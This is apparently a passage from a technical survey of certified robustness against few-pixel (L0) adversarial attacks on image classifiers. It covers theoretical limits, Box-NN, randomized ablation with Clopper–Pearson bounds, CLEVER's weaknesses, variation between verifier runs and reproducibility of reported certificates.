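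3. Whenever a neuron switches, solve the equations again with the new weights.
4. Stop when the altered 7 has exactly the scores of the 3. The method may have taken thousands of steps, but each one changed the same ten pixels, so the L0 distance is at most ten.

The new weights may move the image back across the boundary it has just crossed. With an eleventh pixel, the method can avoid this.

The argument assumes that the network is piecewise linear, that the equations always have a solution, and that the boundaries where neurons switch do not line up in a special way. It also assumes that a pixel can take any real value, including values darker than black or brighter than white. Shamir and colleagues could not rule out that the steps keep shrinking and never reach the end of the path.

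The main obstacle to applying this result to certificates is that it assumes unlimited pixel values, while certificates cover only values between black and white. A network that first clips pixel values to this range is still piecewise linear, but pushing a pixel beyond white has no further effect, so the equations can become unsolvable. The argument also doesn't cover voting classifiers, because a vote count changes in jumps rather than gradually.

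Shamir and colleagues tested the prediction on an MNIST network with one hidden layer of 256 neurons. They gave an image of a 7 the scores of each of the other nine digits by changing the same 11 pixels in different ways, but found no way to do this with 10 pixels. This fits m + 1 closely, though changing only the label is easier than matching all ten scores and may take fewer pixels. They also infer that adversarial training cannot remove such examples, since the trained network is still piecewise linear and has the same number of classes, but their argument does not establish this when pixel values must stay in the legal range.

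### Conditions on the data

Pal and colleagues ask what the data must be like for a robust classifier to exist. Suppose a classifier's error rate is at most δ even when an attacker changes up to ε of the n input values. They prove that at least one class then has a share of at least 1 − δ of its images in a region whose volume is at most

C · e^(−ε²/n), where C = 1/(1 − v)

and v is the volume of all the images to which the classifier gives that label. Pal and colleagues call such a class localized. The proof uses the same kind of isoperimetric theorem as Dai and Gifford's, but turns it round: since few of all possible images can be robust, a class whose images are mostly robust must fit into a small region.

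This necessary condition is weak at the budgets that certificates now reach. For 13 changes to an MNIST image, e^(−ε²/n) is 0.81. If the classifier assigns the label to a tenth of the cube, C is 1.11, and the region can fill up to 90% of the cube. At 100 changes, that limit falls to about three millionths.

The sufficient condition requires separation as well as localization, because two localized classes could occupy the same small region. Each class must have at least a share 1 − δ of its images in its own region, and at most a share γ within 2ε changes of any other class's region. A classifier then exists whose error rate under ε changes is at most δ + γ.

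If only one region is within ε changes of an image, this classifier gives the image that region's label. An image that starts in its class's region is still within ε changes of that region after an attack. It can get a wrong label only if it is also within ε changes of another region, which means the original image was within 2ε changes of that other region. Robustness therefore depends on the distance between the regions, and the proof never uses their volume.

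Real images meet the first condition easily. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) fitted a box around at least 30,000 images of each class in three colour datasets. Most of the images were altered copies of a smaller number of originals. For 32-by-32-pixel photographs of vegetable seeds, the average result corresponds to a volume below 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, and the volume shrank further at higher resolutions.

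They consider separation generally intractable to check for real images. When they attacked networks trained at four resolutions, including adversarially trained ones, the attacks needed a smaller average squared change per input value at higher resolutions. For the seed photographs, the number of values grew 39-fold but this average fell by a smaller factor, so the Euclidean length of the whole change grew. We can therefore infer little from this trend about how many pixels an L0 attacker would need to change. But the average squared change was tiny at every resolution, so localized data do not by themselves make trained networks robust.

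### Boxes instead of votes

Pal and colleagues also built a classifier, Box-NN, from this theory. It stores a list of boxes, each with a label and a range of permitted brightness for every pixel. The distance from an image to a box is the number of pixels outside their ranges, which is also the fewest pixels that would have to change to bring the image inside the box. Box-NN returns the label of the nearest box.

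Let d₁ be the distance to the nearest box and d₂ the distance to the nearest box with a different label. Changing one pixel can raise d₁ by at most 1 and lower d₂ by at most 1. The label therefore stays the same if fewer than (d₂ − d₁)/2 pixels change. The certificate needs no random copies and holds with certainty.

Suppose the "light" box allows brightnesses from 0.5 to 1 at every pixel and the "dark" box allows 0 to 0.4. The six-pixel image with brightnesses from 0.5 to 0.9 is inside the light box and 6 pixels away from the dark box, so changing fewer than 3 pixels cannot change its classification. Blackening three pixels puts the image at distance 3 from both boxes, so the certificate cannot be larger if ties go to "dark".

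The difficulty is finding good boxes. Pal and colleagues start with small boxes around randomly chosen training images and adjust their edges by gradient descent to enlarge the certificates. The number of pixels outside their ranges stays constant until a pixel crosses an edge, so it gives no useful gradient. During training they replace it with the total distance by which pixels lie outside their ranges. They also let all the boxes contribute to the two minimum distances, since otherwise each step would adjust only a few boxes.

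The table compares the median certificates.

| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation, majority rule | 8 | 16 |
| Ablation, runner-up rule | 10 | not compared |
| Feature partition aggregation, simple vote | 9 | not compared |
| Feature partition aggregation, run-off | 12 | not compared |
| Box-NN | 13 | 22 |

Box-NN's lead on MNIST may be overstated. The theorem covers changes to fewer pixels than half the margin d₂ − d₁, but Pal and colleagues' formula for certified accuracy also counts changes to exactly half, which can produce a tie. If their experiments follow the formula, each of Box-NN's medians may be one pixel too high, in which case it would only equal the best partition on MNIST. A one-pixel error would not remove its 6-pixel lead on Fashion-MNIST, but that comparison includes only the oldest of the other certificates.

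At small budgets, some of the voting classifiers certify more images than Box-NN, which has lower accuracy on unmodified images in exchange for larger certificates. Pal and colleagues report that the boxes are harder to learn on more complicated datasets, and they give no results for CIFAR-10 or ImageNet.

### Nature or method

MNIST certificates are small in large part because of the certification methods. The median rose from 8 pixels to 12 or 13 on the same images, and ablation's formula also limits how large its certificates can be. The newer medians exceed 9 pixels, the limit for a typical image when all black-and-white images count equally, so digits evidently lie farther from their class boundaries than typical images do.

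The task does limit how large a guarantee can be. If two correctly labelled images from different classes differ in D pixels, their certified radii must add up to less than D, since otherwise some image between them would need both labels. A large enough change can also add something new to an image. Dai and Gifford note that their limit applies to people too, and illustrate it with a line drawing of a parachute laid over a photograph. A thin line across a 28 by 28 image takes about 28 pixels, so a guarantee of that size might require a classifier to ignore strokes that a person would read as part of a digit. Current median guarantees are about half that size.

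Trained systems can fail on much smaller changes than these. Balkanski and colleagues attacked cheque-reading software used by US banks and made it misread the amount on 19 of 111 cheques. When the software misread a cheque with high confidence, they had flipped an average of about 12 pixels in the amount written in figures and 15 in the amount written in words, in images about 1,000 pixels wide.

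A robust classifier may also exist but be very hard to learn. In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) construct a problem in which an accurate classifier is easy to learn and a robust one exists, but learning the robust one takes an exponential amount of data. In their experiments on CIFAR-10 and other datasets, the amount of training data was the main factor in robust performance. They studied small perturbations in general, not L0 attacks specifically. If the same holds for L0, large certificates on CIFAR-10 will require more training images as well as better proofs.

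## Sampling error in a single certificate

Ablation and random replacement estimate the leading label's vote share from a random sample of copies, so their certificates hold only with a stated probability. At the usual sample sizes, this uncertainty reduces an MNIST certificate by at most one pixel, and often not at all.

### Two samples for one certificate

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, devised the standard procedure for classifiers that vote on copies with Gaussian noise. Levine and Feizi adopted it for ablation, with these settings:

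1. Classify 1,000 randomly erased copies and note the label with the most votes.
2. Classify 10,000 new copies and count the votes for that label.
3. From the count, calculate a lower bound on the label's true share. The method must give a bound that is too high for at most 5% of possible samples.
4. Use the bound in place of the true share when looking up the certified radius. If the bound is not above one half, abstain, which means giving no certificate.

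The second step needs new copies because the label that leads in the first sample may have won partly by luck, and counting the same votes again would overstate its share. The first sample can be small because a wrong pick rarely leads to a false certificate. A label that is not the true leader has at most half of the votes, so the bound will almost always fall below one half and the program will abstain. Cohen and colleagues used 100 copies for the first step and 100,000 for the second, with a confidence level of 99.9%.

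The procedure treats all the remaining votes as if they went to one rival class. Cohen and colleagues found this reasonable for Gaussian noise, because most of those votes usually went to a single runner-up. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, found a larger loss in certified radius. On CIFAR-10 with strong Gaussian noise, using a separate upper bound on the runner-up's share raised the average certified Euclidean radius from 0.50 to 0.61. The permitted 0.1% chance of error has to cover both bounds, but how Voráček divided it between them made no significant difference.

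### The Clopper–Pearson bound

The third step uses a bound that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. If the true share is p, the number of votes in a sample of n copies follows the binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. For an observed count of x votes and a permitted error rate α, the bound is

the smallest p for which Pr[at least x votes out of n] > α.

Suppose a label gets 90 votes out of 100. If its true share were 0.80, it would get 90 or more votes in fewer than 1% of samples, so the lower bound excludes 0.80. This probability rises with the true share and reaches 5% at about 0.836, which is the lower bound at 95% confidence. The calculation uses exact binomial probabilities, so it is valid for small samples too.

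The table applies the bound to an MNIST image with 45 visible pixels per copy. The middle columns assume the label gets 90% of the votes, and the last two assume it gets all of them.

| Copies | Bound at 90% of votes | Certified radius | Bound at 100% of votes | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.836 | 6 | 0.970 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 0.883 | 8 | 0.997 | 11 |
| 10,000 | 0.895 | 8 | 0.9997 | 11 |

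A radius of 7 requires a share above 0.840, and the bound from 100 copies falls just below that. A radius of 8 requires 0.878, which the bound from 1,000 copies exceeds. More copies do not increase the certified radius further, because a radius of 9 requires 0.914 and the label has only 90% of the votes.

With only 100 copies, the result also depends heavily on chance. The same image could easily get 85 votes in one sample and 95 in another, which would give radii of 5 and 8. With 10,000 copies, the vote share is rarely more than half a percentage point from 90%, and the radius is almost always 8.

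If all n sampled copies agree, the bound is α^(1/n), which is below 1 because a few of the copies outside the sample might vote differently. At 95% confidence, certifying 11 pixels takes 151 unanimous votes. That radius is the most that ablation can certify with 45 visible pixels, however many copies are sampled.

Under Gaussian noise, by contrast, the certified radius grows without limit as the share approaches 1, so the sample size determines the largest radius that can be certified. With 100,000 unanimous votes at 99.9% confidence, that maximum is about 3.8 times the standard deviation of the noise. Cohen and colleagues' graphs of certified accuracy drop abruptly to zero at this radius.

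Sampling error matters more for ablation on ImageNet because each extra pixel in the budget adds much less to the required share of votes. With 500 visible pixels, an extra pixel adds about half a percentage point near the median certificate, compared with three or four points in the MNIST example. An image can reach the ceiling of 69 pixels only if at most three of the 10,000 copies receive another label.

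### One image at a time

The 95% confidence level means that, for any one image, at most 5% of the possible random samples of copies give a bound above the true share. If a program certifies all 10,000 MNIST test images this way, an average of up to 500 certificates could be false.

The real number is probably much smaller, because a bound that is too high produces a false certificate only if it also exceeds the share required for the next radius. The image with 90% of the votes would be wrongly certified for a ninth pixel only if its bound exceeded 0.914, and with 10,000 copies the chance of that is far below one in a million. The risk approaches 5% only for images whose true share is just short of a required value. Even a false certificate does not mean that an attack exists, since the proof assumes the worst possible base classifier.

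Cohen and colleagues show how to correct certified accuracy for false certificates. Let A be the measured certified accuracy on m test images, α the permitted error rate per image, and η the permitted chance that the corrected figure is itself wrong. The true certified accuracy is then at least

[A − α − √(2α(1 − α) ln(1/η)/m) − ln(1/η)/(3m)] / (1 − α).

For 10,000 images, α = 5% and η = 0.1%, a measured accuracy of 50% guarantees an accuracy of only 46.5%. Guaranteeing a median certificate of 8 pixels requires a measured accuracy of at least 53.3% at 8 pixels. Lowering α to 0.1% raises the guarantee for a measured 50% to 49.8% and reduces the permitted number of false certificates from 500 to 10. Cohen and colleagues applied the correction to 500 ImageNet images at α = 0.1% and found the difference negligible.

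Levine and Feizi reported uncorrected results at α = 5%, but their medians were the same when they switched to Lee and colleagues' settings of 100,000 copies and 99.9% confidence. For the image with 90% of the votes, these settings raise the bound only from 0.895 to 0.897, because the stricter confidence level offsets part of the gain from the larger sample. Few images are close enough to a required share for such a small change to matter.

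### The ideal vote and the classifier in use

The certificate applies to the ideal classifier, which counts the votes of all possible copies. In practice, the classifier has to sample copies again for every new image, including an attacked one, so its prediction can differ from the ideal classifier's even when the certificate is correct.

Cohen and colleagues therefore test whether chance could explain the leading label's margin. Their program calculates how often a fair coin would divide the votes for the top two labels at least as unevenly. If this probability is at most α, the program returns the leading label, and otherwise it abstains. This keeps the chance of returning a label other than the ideal classifier's to at most α. If α is 5% for both the certificate and the prediction, the chance of a wrong label within the certified radius is at most 10%, but the chance of abstaining has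 no such limit.

An attacker can make the program abstain by pushing the vote close to a tie. For the image whose leading label has 90% of the votes, changing 8 pixels lowers that share to 52.2% in the worst case, and a single rival gets the other 47.8%. The label still leads, so the certificate is correct, but the program abstains about 73% of the time with 1,000 copies, compared with less than 1% with 10,000. To prevent this, Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius within which the leading label keeps a minimum margin.

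Abstentions are much rarer on unmodified images. Levine and Feizi's classifiers, which used 10,000 copies per prediction, abstained on 0.45% of MNIST images with 45 visible pixels and on 5.65% with five. On CIFAR-10, the rate fell from 1.76% with 25 visible pixels to 0.53% with 150. Levine and Feizi count abstentions as errors when they report accuracy.

Predictions can use fewer copies than certificates if an occasional abstention is acceptable. One of Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifiers abstained on 12% of the images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. Its accuracy rose only from 65% to 69%, because it would have mislabelled most of the images on which it abstained with 100 copies. A prediction with 100 copies took 0.15 seconds, while a certificate with 100,000 took 110 seconds.

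### Tighter bounds and smaller samples

The Clopper–Pearson bound is slightly too cautious. A sample of n copies has only n + 1 possible counts, so only n + 1 different bounds are possible, and for most true shares the chance of error is below α. Voráček removes this slack by adding a random number W between 0 and 1. The new bound is the smallest p for which

Pr[more than x votes] + W · Pr[exactly x votes] > α.

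The chance of error is now exactly α, and Voráček proves that no other valid bound excludes too-low values of the share more often. The gain is largest for nearly unanimous votes. In the MNIST example, 100 unanimous votes always gave a radius of 10 pixels under the old bound, but the new one gives 11 with a probability of about 37%. The program must draw W only once per certificate, because redrawing until the result improves would invalidate the guarantee. For the image with 900 votes out of 1,000, W can raise the bound by only about a tenth of a percentage point, which is too little to change the radius.

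Stopping early saves even more copies. Suppose a program only has to decide whether the image with 90% of the votes has a certified radius of at least 4 pixels, which requires a share of 0.711. At 95% confidence, the best possible test needs about 30 copies on average, compared with about 200 for 7 pixels and 1,300 for 8. A fixed sample of 10,000 is much larger than any of these. But a program can't recalculate the ordinary bound after every vote and stop once it reaches the required share, because each check adds another chance of error and the total would exceed 5%.

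Voráček uses confidence sequences, which are bounds that hold after every vote simultaneously. One version is based on an imaginary betting game for each possible share p:

1. Before each vote, a gambler divides all their money between "the copy votes for the label" and "it does not", in proportion to the votes so far.
2. A correct bet on the label pays 1/p times the stake, and a correct bet against it pays 1/(1 − p) times the stake. If the true share is p, the game is fair.
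3. In a fair game, the chance that the gambler's money ever grows 20-fold is at most 5%. If it does grow 20-fold, the program rules out p.

The program does not have to play each game separately, because the bets are the same for every p. It stops as soon as the shares it has not ruled out are all above or all below the required value.

Voráček compared the betting method with an earlier one that tries samples of 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000 copies in turn, each with a quarter of the permitted error. On CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise, the betting method needed an average of 531 copies to decide whether an image was certifiable at a Euclidean radius of 0.5, while the earlier method needed 1,976. The standard fixed sample is 100,000 copies. Over twelve such comparisons with two kinds of noise, the betting method used 15% to 73% fewer copies than the earlier method.

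These experiments measured attacks by Euclidean length or the sum of absolute changes, not by L0 distance. But both of Voráček's methods use only the votes, so they apply unchanged to ablation. Early stopping makes certification faster but does not enlarge the certificates.

The earlier stopping method comes from *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2021), which also uses an ensemble of networks as the base classifier. The paper deals with Gaussian noise and Euclidean length. Averaging the networks' scores makes the answer vary less from copy to copy, which can raise the true vote share, while adding copies only measures that share more precisely. In the MNIST example, raising the share from 90% to 92% would give a ninth pixel, which no increase in the number of copies can do. However, an ensemble takes more computation because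 every copy has to pass through every network.

Jia and colleagues tested their better estimate, which bounds all the labels' shares at once, on L0. Later work on estimation includes *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing* (2025).

### CLEVER, an estimate without a guarantee

The CLEVER score also relies on random samples, but it has no confidence level. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, designed it for ordinary networks, including ones too large for a verifier. It is based on a valid theorem. If the predicted class leads a rival by a margin g, and no change of unit length can reduce that margin by more than L, then any successful attack must have a length of at least g/L. L is the largest gradient of the margin anywhere near the image, which is infeasible to compute exactly for a large network.

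Weng and colleagues estimate it in three steps:

1. Choose 1,024 random points near the image, calculate the size of the gradient at each, and keep the largest value. Repeat this 500 times.
2. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the 500 values. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, gives this as the usual form for the maxima of a quantity with an upper limit.
3. Take the upper end of the fitted distribution as L, and divide the margin by it to get the score.

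The fitted distribution matched the sampled values well on nearly all images, but the score sometimes exceeded the size of the perturbation in a successful attack, which is impossible for a valid lower bound. This happened for up to 25% of images on Inception-v3, an ImageNet network, depending on the target class, and for at most 4% on two other ImageNet networks. Weng and colleagues report that the excess on Inception-v3 was fairly small.

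A vote share is easier to bound than a maximum, because a maximum can depend entirely on a tiny region that no sample hits. A vote share is an average of yes-or-no answers, so a rare kind of copy can change it only slightly, and the binomial distribution limits the possible error for any base classifier.

*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) constructs an example of this failure. It starts with a network that is easy to fool and rounds every input pixel to one of about 255 levels. This hardly affects the network's answers or its vulnerability, but it turns a smooth change in brightness into a staircase that is flat almost everywhere. The sampled gradients are therefore all zero, and CLEVER gives the network the highest possible score. The theorem does not allow sudden jumps, but replacing them with very steep ramps satisfies its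 conditions, and the samples will still almost always miss the ramps. Goodfellow adds that rounding in the computer's arithmetic can have the same effect by accident, without any warning to the user. He concludes that CLEVER's estimate of a lower bound is not itself a lower bound.

*On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) responds that CLEVER uses the network's raw scores, which avoids one common cause of vanishing gradients, and that its many random points are likely to escape any small region where gradients are misleading. It treats layers that round their input as a separate case. Both features make failure less likely on ordinary networks, but neither gives an upper limit on its probability, whereas the Clopper–Pearson bound does so for a vote.

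CLEVER also gives no score for L0, because it covers only distances that depend on the size of a change, and L0 counts only how many pixels change. Its average Euclidean score for an undefended convolutional network on MNIST was 0.72, while changing one pixel from black to white has a Euclidean length of 1. Even if the score were a proven bound, it would not rule out a successful one-pixel attack on a typical image.

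## Variation between models, test images, runs and counting rules

Classifying enough copies of an image removes nearly all the sampling error from its certificate. Published figures combine results for many images, so they also depend on which images the researchers tested, how they trained the network, how long they let a program run and what they counted as a pixel. Some of these choices change a result by less than a pixel, while others reduce a median from 63 pixels to 0 or cut the number of proofs by more than half.

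### The number of test images

Certified accuracy on a sample of images estimates certified accuracy on all images of the same kind. If the true accuracy is p and the sample contains n images, the standard error (the typical distance between the sample's accuracy and the true one) is √(p(1 − p)/n). It is largest when p is 50%, the level that determines a median. In about 95% of samples, the accuracy is within two standard errors of the true one.

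| Images | Where researchers used this number | Standard error near 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | FocusBranch on CIFAR-10 and on its largest MNIST network | 16 points |
| 100 | FocusBranch on each of its other networks | 5 points |
| 275 | Levine and Feizi's attack on their MNIST classifier | 3 points |
| 400 | Levine and Feizi's ImageNet certificates | 2.5 points |
| 1,000 | The σ-zero attack on ImageNet | 1.6 points |
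| 10,000 | The full MNIST or CIFAR-10 test set | 0.5 points |

With 100 images, a measured certified accuracy of 50% is compatible with a true value from about 40% to 60%. For the 275 attacked images, the 95% confidence interval for the median runs roughly from the 121st to the 154th smallest attack. The width of this interval in pixels depends on how much the attack sizes vary.

Comparing two classifiers on the same images is more precise, because only the images on which they disagree affect the difference. If they disagree on D images, chance alone typically produces a difference of about √D images. Levine and Feizi's ImageNet classifier with 2,000 visible pixels labelled six more of the 400 images correctly than the one with 1,000. Chance would typically produce a difference of that size if the two disagreed on 40 images. The classifier with 500 visible pixels labelled 33 fewer correctly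 than the one with 1,000, which would be hard to explain by chance even if they disagreed on 100 images.

Verification studies often reuse the same images. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen tested the first 100 images of each test set. Deng and colleagues evidently used the same ones, since both groups report identical numbers of correctly labelled images for the six networks that both tested on 100 images. This makes the programs easier to compare, but an unusually easy set of 100 digits would raise the results for every MNIST network. FocusBranch's certified accuracy of 58% at five pixels combines 1,100 results from about 200 different images. Its standard error is 1.5 points if the results are treated as independent, but would be about 4 points if each image were equally hard for every network.

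### Why the ImageNet median can drop to zero

Levine and Feizi's three ImageNet classifiers have very different medians depending on whether misclassified images count.

| Visible pixels k | Correctly labelled, out of 400 | Median, correctly labelled images | Median, all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 211 | 63 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 244 | 33 | 16 |
| 2,000 | 250 | 16 | 11 |

The classifier with 500 visible pixels has the largest certificates by one measure and the smallest by the other. Over all 400 images, the median is the 200th largest certificate. With 211 correctly labelled images, that is the 12th smallest certificate among them, so the median of 0 describes the weakest 6% of the correctly labelled images. For the other two classifiers, it is the 45th smallest of 244 and the 51st smallest of 250, or about a fifth of the way up. (These positions are approximate, because the program draws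 separate random copies to measure accuracy and to compute certificates.)

The three medians in the last column therefore describe different parts of the distribution. The first median is also only just defined. If the classifier's true accuracy is 52.75%, its measured accuracy would fall below one half in about one in eight samples of 400 images, and it would then have no median certificate.

Certified accuracy at a fixed radius is more stable than the median, because one image can change it by only a quarter of a percentage point. Plotting certified accuracy against the radius also distinguishes a classifier with many large certificates and many errors from one with moderate certificates throughout, even when their medians are similar.

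On MNIST, accuracy is far above one half, so misclassified images have little effect on the median. But a small change in certified accuracy can move the median by a whole pixel. If 50.1% of the images have a certificate of at least 8 pixels, the median is 8, but if only 49.9% do, it is 7. With 10,000 test images, both percentages are well within one standard error of 50%. The median is 7 pixels at k = 35 and k = 50 but 8 at k = 40 and k = 45, which may be due to a difference this small.

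### The network that casts the votes

Two networks trained for the same task can produce different certificates from the same images. Levine and Feizi tested one design choice, how to represent an erased pixel. They compared their encoding, which doubles the number of channels, with filling each erased pixel with the average brightness of the training images.

| Dataset | Code for an erased pixel | Accuracy | Median certificate |
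|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, k = 45 | Doubled channels | 96.72% | 8 |
| MNIST, k = 45 | Average brightness | 96.27% | 7 |
| CIFAR-10, k = 75 | Doubled channels | 78.25% | 7 |
| CIFAR-10, k = 75 | Average brightness | 77.71% | 7 |

The difference is small because few real pixels have the average grey value, so the network can still distinguish missing pixels from real ones. On MNIST, the simpler code lowered accuracy by 0.45 points, as much as reducing k from 45 to 40 did with the original code.

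The table has one result for each code, and retraining the same network from a different random start would also change the result slightly. Levine and Feizi's main MNIST experiment gives indirect evidence of how much. They trained twenty networks with k from 5 to 100, and accuracy rose at every step, even when the rise was only a few hundredths of a point. If retraining typically changed accuracy by half a point, accuracy would almost certainly have fallen at some of these steps. The 0.45-point loss is therefore probably real. The loss of a pixel is less certain, because a very small change in the votes could have caused it.

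Architecture also has a modest effect. On CIFAR-10, replacing ResNet18 with the larger ResNet50 raised the average vote share of the correct class by 1.1 to 1.7 percentage points for every k from 50 to 150, and lowered it by 0.1 points for k = 25. With k = 75, the gain was 1.1 points, but certifying one more pixel near the median certificate requires about 4.3 points, so the larger network would not add a pixel for most images. Levine and Feizi computed certificates only for ResNet18, because running ResNet50 on 10,000 copies of every image would have taken much more computation.

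Overfitting has a larger effect. With k = 25 on CIFAR-10, the average vote share of the correct class fell from 83.2% on training images to 57.7% on test images. For a single image, the same drop would reduce the certificate from 16 pixels to 3. Certificates measured on training images would therefore greatly overstate robustness on new images, although each would be a valid guarantee for its own image.

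### Why the number of proofs changes between runs

The number of images that a verifier proves robust within a time limit can change from run to run, even with the same network and images. A proof from one run remains valid even if a later run times out on that image.

CoVerD and FocusBranch both plan each search from a random sample of pixel sets and the time it takes to check them. Both programs set the random seed to 42 plus the image's position in the list, which makes the sample repeatable. The measured times can still vary between runs because they depend on what else the computer is doing.

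Deng and colleagues repeated one experiment with the same settings. They used 70 candidate images and a fully connected network with 1,000 neurons that they had trained against L0 changes, and they allowed changes to at most five pixels. The experiment ran on one graphics card without parallel processing.

| Program | Proofs in the first run | Proofs in the second run |
|---|---|---|
| FocusBranch | 15 | 18 |
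| CoVerD with the tighter bound | 18 | 12 |

CoVerD was ahead by three images in the first run and behind by six in the second. One repetition on one network is not enough to estimate the usual variation, but it suggests that differences of a few images mean little. In the main experiments, the full FocusBranch proved 61 of the same 70 images robust, and a version that always started at the highest level proved 56. This gap is no larger than the change in CoVerD's count between the two runs. But the main experiments used four graphics cards, so fewer images may have been close to the time limit.

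Deng and colleagues attribute the variation mostly to the choice of later splits. Repeated runs of FocusBranch almost always started at the same level with the same covering design. But when every sampled set of a given size was safe, the program estimated the success rate at 100%, which implied that such sets would never need splitting. Several sizes could reach 100% and take almost the same time, so tiny differences in measured time decided which one the program used.

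An estimate of 100% is also too optimistic. If none of 800 sampled sets fails, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.37% at 95% confidence. Covering every set of five pixels with blocks of 50 takes at least 1.15 million blocks. At that rate, a design of this minimum size would have about 4,300 failed proofs, each requiring further splitting.

A later version of FocusBranch fits a straight line to the measured times and a smooth curve to the success rates. The curve falls as the sets get larger and normally stays below 100%. This version chose the same plan every time in Deng and colleagues' tests, but their published results come from the earlier version.

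The time limit also affects the count. On the largest network, where Deng and colleagues allowed an hour per image, FocusBranch proved eight images robust and the improved CoVerD proved seven, but one of FocusBranch's proofs took 52 minutes. With the usual limit of 30 minutes, both programs would have proved seven. FocusBranch also skips an image if the predicted time for it is more than twice the limit, which can only lower FocusBranch's count.

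Hardware can matter even more. With four graphics cards and batches of sets, FocusBranch completed 1,020 of the 1,400 proofs it attempted at five and six pixels. On one card without batches, it completed 432. These counts include three-pixel tests on the two hardest networks. FocusBranch also sampled fewer sets before planning in the one-card run, so its plans were less reliable. In that run, CoVerD completed proofs for 32 images that FocusBranch did not, but FocusBranch completed each of them in under two minutes when it ran in parallel.

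Average running times can be misleading because each program's average covers only the images it verified. On one small network, FocusBranch was 4.7 times as fast as CoVerD on the images that both verified. Its overall average was still higher, at 275 seconds over 38 images compared with CoVerD's 116 seconds over 26, because it also verified harder images. Leaving out unsuccessful runs on a single image causes a similar problem. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen ran CoVerD three times on each image, and for one image they left out a run that reached the five-hour limit, so the reported average for that image is too low.

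The share of candidates verified also depends on which attacks researchers ran first. FocusBranch left 99 candidates undecided at five pixels. If a better attack broke 50 of them, those 50 would no longer be candidates, and the share verified would rise from 87% to 93% without any new proofs. Certified accuracy over all the test images would not change.

An image can be counted as verified if any run proves it robust, because a correct verifier never proves a false statement. Combining runs can therefore increase the number of proofs. The same approach is not valid for a voting certificate, because repeating the random sampling until the result improves increases the chance of a false guarantee.

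### A faulty verifier

A verifier's result is certain only if its program is correct. auto_LiRPA is a library that computes linear bounds for neural networks, including bounds for L0 changes. Deng and colleagues left it out of their comparison because it reported some images as verified even though σ-zero and the other verifiers had already found attacks within the budget.

The cause was that the L0 part of the library always used 0 and 1 as the limits on input values, whatever limits the user supplied. Many networks first standardize each image by subtracting an average brightness and dividing by a measure of spread, so the values no longer lie between 0 and 1.

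Suppose standardization maps black to −2 and white to 2. If a pixel has a positive weight w in the linear bound, changing it from white to black lowers the bound by 4w. The program uses 0 as the lowest pixel value, so it subtracts only 2w. It therefore underestimates how much an attacker can lower the bound, and the bound it computes can stay above zero even when the attacker can change the label.

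Deng and colleagues stress that the method is sound. It performs the same calculation as FocusBranch at level 0 when the library's optional tuning of the linear bounds is switched off, except that the two programs count colour channels differently. The error came from running code written for one input range on networks that use another.

Running a strong attack on certified images can expose such errors, because a successful attack within the certified radius proves the certificate is false. But a false certificate would go unnoticed if no attack succeeded. A second verifier with separately written code can catch some of these cases.

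### Channels counted as pixels

Some papers count colour channels separately and others count whole pixels, but both can appear to report the same quantity. Levine and Feizi compare their ImageNet median of 16 with Lee and colleagues' median of 1, which counts channels and becomes 0 in whole pixels.

The σ-zero attack also changes each channel value separately. Cinà and colleagues report that it needed to change a median of 11 values to fool one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network and 32 to fool the most robust network in their main comparison. Because each pixel has three channel values, 11 changed values can lie in 4 to 11 pixels, and 32 can lie in 11 to 32 pixels. Finding the median number of pixels would therefore require a record of which values the attack changed.

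Even that record would not give the smallest number of pixels needed, because σ-zero minimizes the number of changed values, regardless of how many pixels they are in. Under a pixel budget, changing all three channels of a pixel counts the same as changing one. For example, a perturbation that changes five values in five pixels is better by σ-zero's measure than one that changes six values in two pixels, even though it uses three more pixels.

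This difference affected which attacks the FocusBranch experiments used. Deng and colleagues used σ-zero to find attackable images in MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, where each pixel has only one value. For CIFAR-10, they relied on attacks that earlier work had found under a pixel budget. With a budget of three pixels, an attacker can change up to nine values, so a search limited to three changed values would miss many of these attacks.

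### What a reproducible result needs

Another researcher needs the following information to repeat a certified result or compare it with a new one:

- the trained network, including how it scales its input and the limits on each input value, and the spread of results over several training runs if the claim concerns a training method
- the positions of the test images in the dataset, and how the figures treat wrong labels, abstentions and images with a known attack
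- whether the budget counts pixels or channels
- certified accuracy at several radii, not just the median
- for a voting classifier, the number of copies and the confidence level
- for a verifier, the software version, random seeds, hardware, number of parallel processes and time limit, with undecided images listed separately from those that an attack has broken

Deng and colleagues supply much of this, including a label for the exact version of the code that produced their results. They also list the time taken on each image for their two hardest networks. A similar list of certificates and known attacks for every test image would let readers calculate a median with or without the misclassified images, compare two methods on the same images, and find any certificate that a known attack contradicts.

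## Adversarial training against sparse attacks

Adversarial training gives no guarantee about the finished network, unlike certified training, which trains on a provable bound. Researchers therefore judge it by the network's robust accuracy under attack. The best-known result on CIFAR-10 is about 62% with 20 changed pixels. This is only an upper limit on the network's true robust accuracy, and attacks confined to small patches of the image have already lowered it to about 47%.

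### Why gradient attacks get stuck

Adversarial training needs a fast attack because it runs the attack on every batch of training images. Projected gradient descent is the usual choice, but under an L0 budget, projecting back to the nearest permitted image can undo the previous gradient step.

For example, in the small network from the section on verifiers, the neuron for the top row of the six-pixel image (0.9, 0.8 and 0.7) outputs 1.4, and the neuron for the bottom row (0.6, 0.6 and 0.5) outputs 0.7. The margin of "light" over "dark" is the sum of these outputs minus 0.5, or 1.6. Blackening any single pixel lowers the margin by that pixel's brightness, but neither output can fall below 0.

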